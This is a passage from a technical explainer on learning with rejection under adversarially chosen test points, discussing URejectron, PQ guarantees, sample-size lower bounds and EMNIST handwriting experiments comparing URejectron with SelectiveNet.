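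Several other algorithms keep their guarantees in this setting. URejectron, which chooses its rejection region without labels, has the same ε*. Goel and colleagues show that outlier removal works on adversarially chosen points, so their PQ results for noiseless labels carry over, including the one for halfspaces under a Gaussian. They focus on noiseless labels because there is no underlying test distribution to connect the labels of replaced points to the training labels.

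Learners that build their selector without any test data are safe for a simpler reason. These include the disagreement-region selector for homogeneous halfspaces, the parity learner that accepts the span of its training data, and the halfspace learner with membership queries. When training succeeds, they label every accepted point correctly, so editing the test points can't cause an error. Their selectors are also fixed before the true test points are drawn, so their abstention rate on those points is about the same as on P.

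A PQ guarantee isn't enough by itself because it applies to a Q fixed in advance, while this adversary chooses its points after seeing the training data. The guarantee also doesn't stop a selector from singling out the true test points.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that when there is an adversary, both the number of training points and the number of test points must be at least on the order of v/ε² for some classes. Their lower bound for ordinary PQ learning applies only to training points and leaves open whether far fewer test points might suffice.

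The adversary can exploit a small test set. Suppose f gives label 1 to exactly four points of a large finite domain, so v = 4, and the learner has 10,000 test points. The adversary picks 200 true test points with label 0 that never appeared in training, and two other unseen points with label 1. It includes each of these 202 points 49 times and fills the remaining places with an easy point. The learner can't tell the two kinds of unseen points apart. If it rejects all 202, it loses at least 200 true test points, or 2%. If it labels them all 0, it makes 98 errors, or about 1%.

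### The experiments on handwritten letters

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version of URejectron on two mixtures with a = 50%. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) from EMNIST, a public collection of handwriting. Each test set had 48,000 images, half of them new lower-case images of the same letters.

The other half of the *natural* test set consisted of capital versions of these letters, with unchanged labels. The other half of the *adversarial* test set consisted of the altered copies of misclassified letters described in the first section. For each of the eight letters, it contained 3,000 copies of one image, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

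The method, also described in the first section, amounts to a single round of URejectron. The experiments used a random forest and a small neural network, which had error rates of 3.6% and 1.3% on ordinary letters. The paper plots the error rate among accepted test images against the rejection rate on P, and reports that a suitable cut-off makes both rates low on both test sets. The text gives no numbers for these curves.

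It does give figures for SelectiveNet:

| Images | Rejection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters (P) | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural test set | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial test set | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well without unlabelled test data, because a capital letter looks unusual by itself. It failed on the copies because each one looks like an ordinary letter.

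The 76.78% figure can't be the error rate on the whole adversarial test set if the other figures are right. Half of that set is ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never misclassifies. Even if all its rejections were ordinary letters, the copies would make up only 66% of the images it accepted. The figure may be the error rate on the copies alone.

The adversarial test was also easy for a method that compares test data with training data, because 24,000 of the images were near-duplicates of eight originals. An adversary who used thousands of different misclassified images would not create such dense clusters. The experiment therefore shows that unlabelled test data helps against repeated images, but it gives little evidence about more varied attacks or about mixtures in which only 5% of the points are out of distribution.
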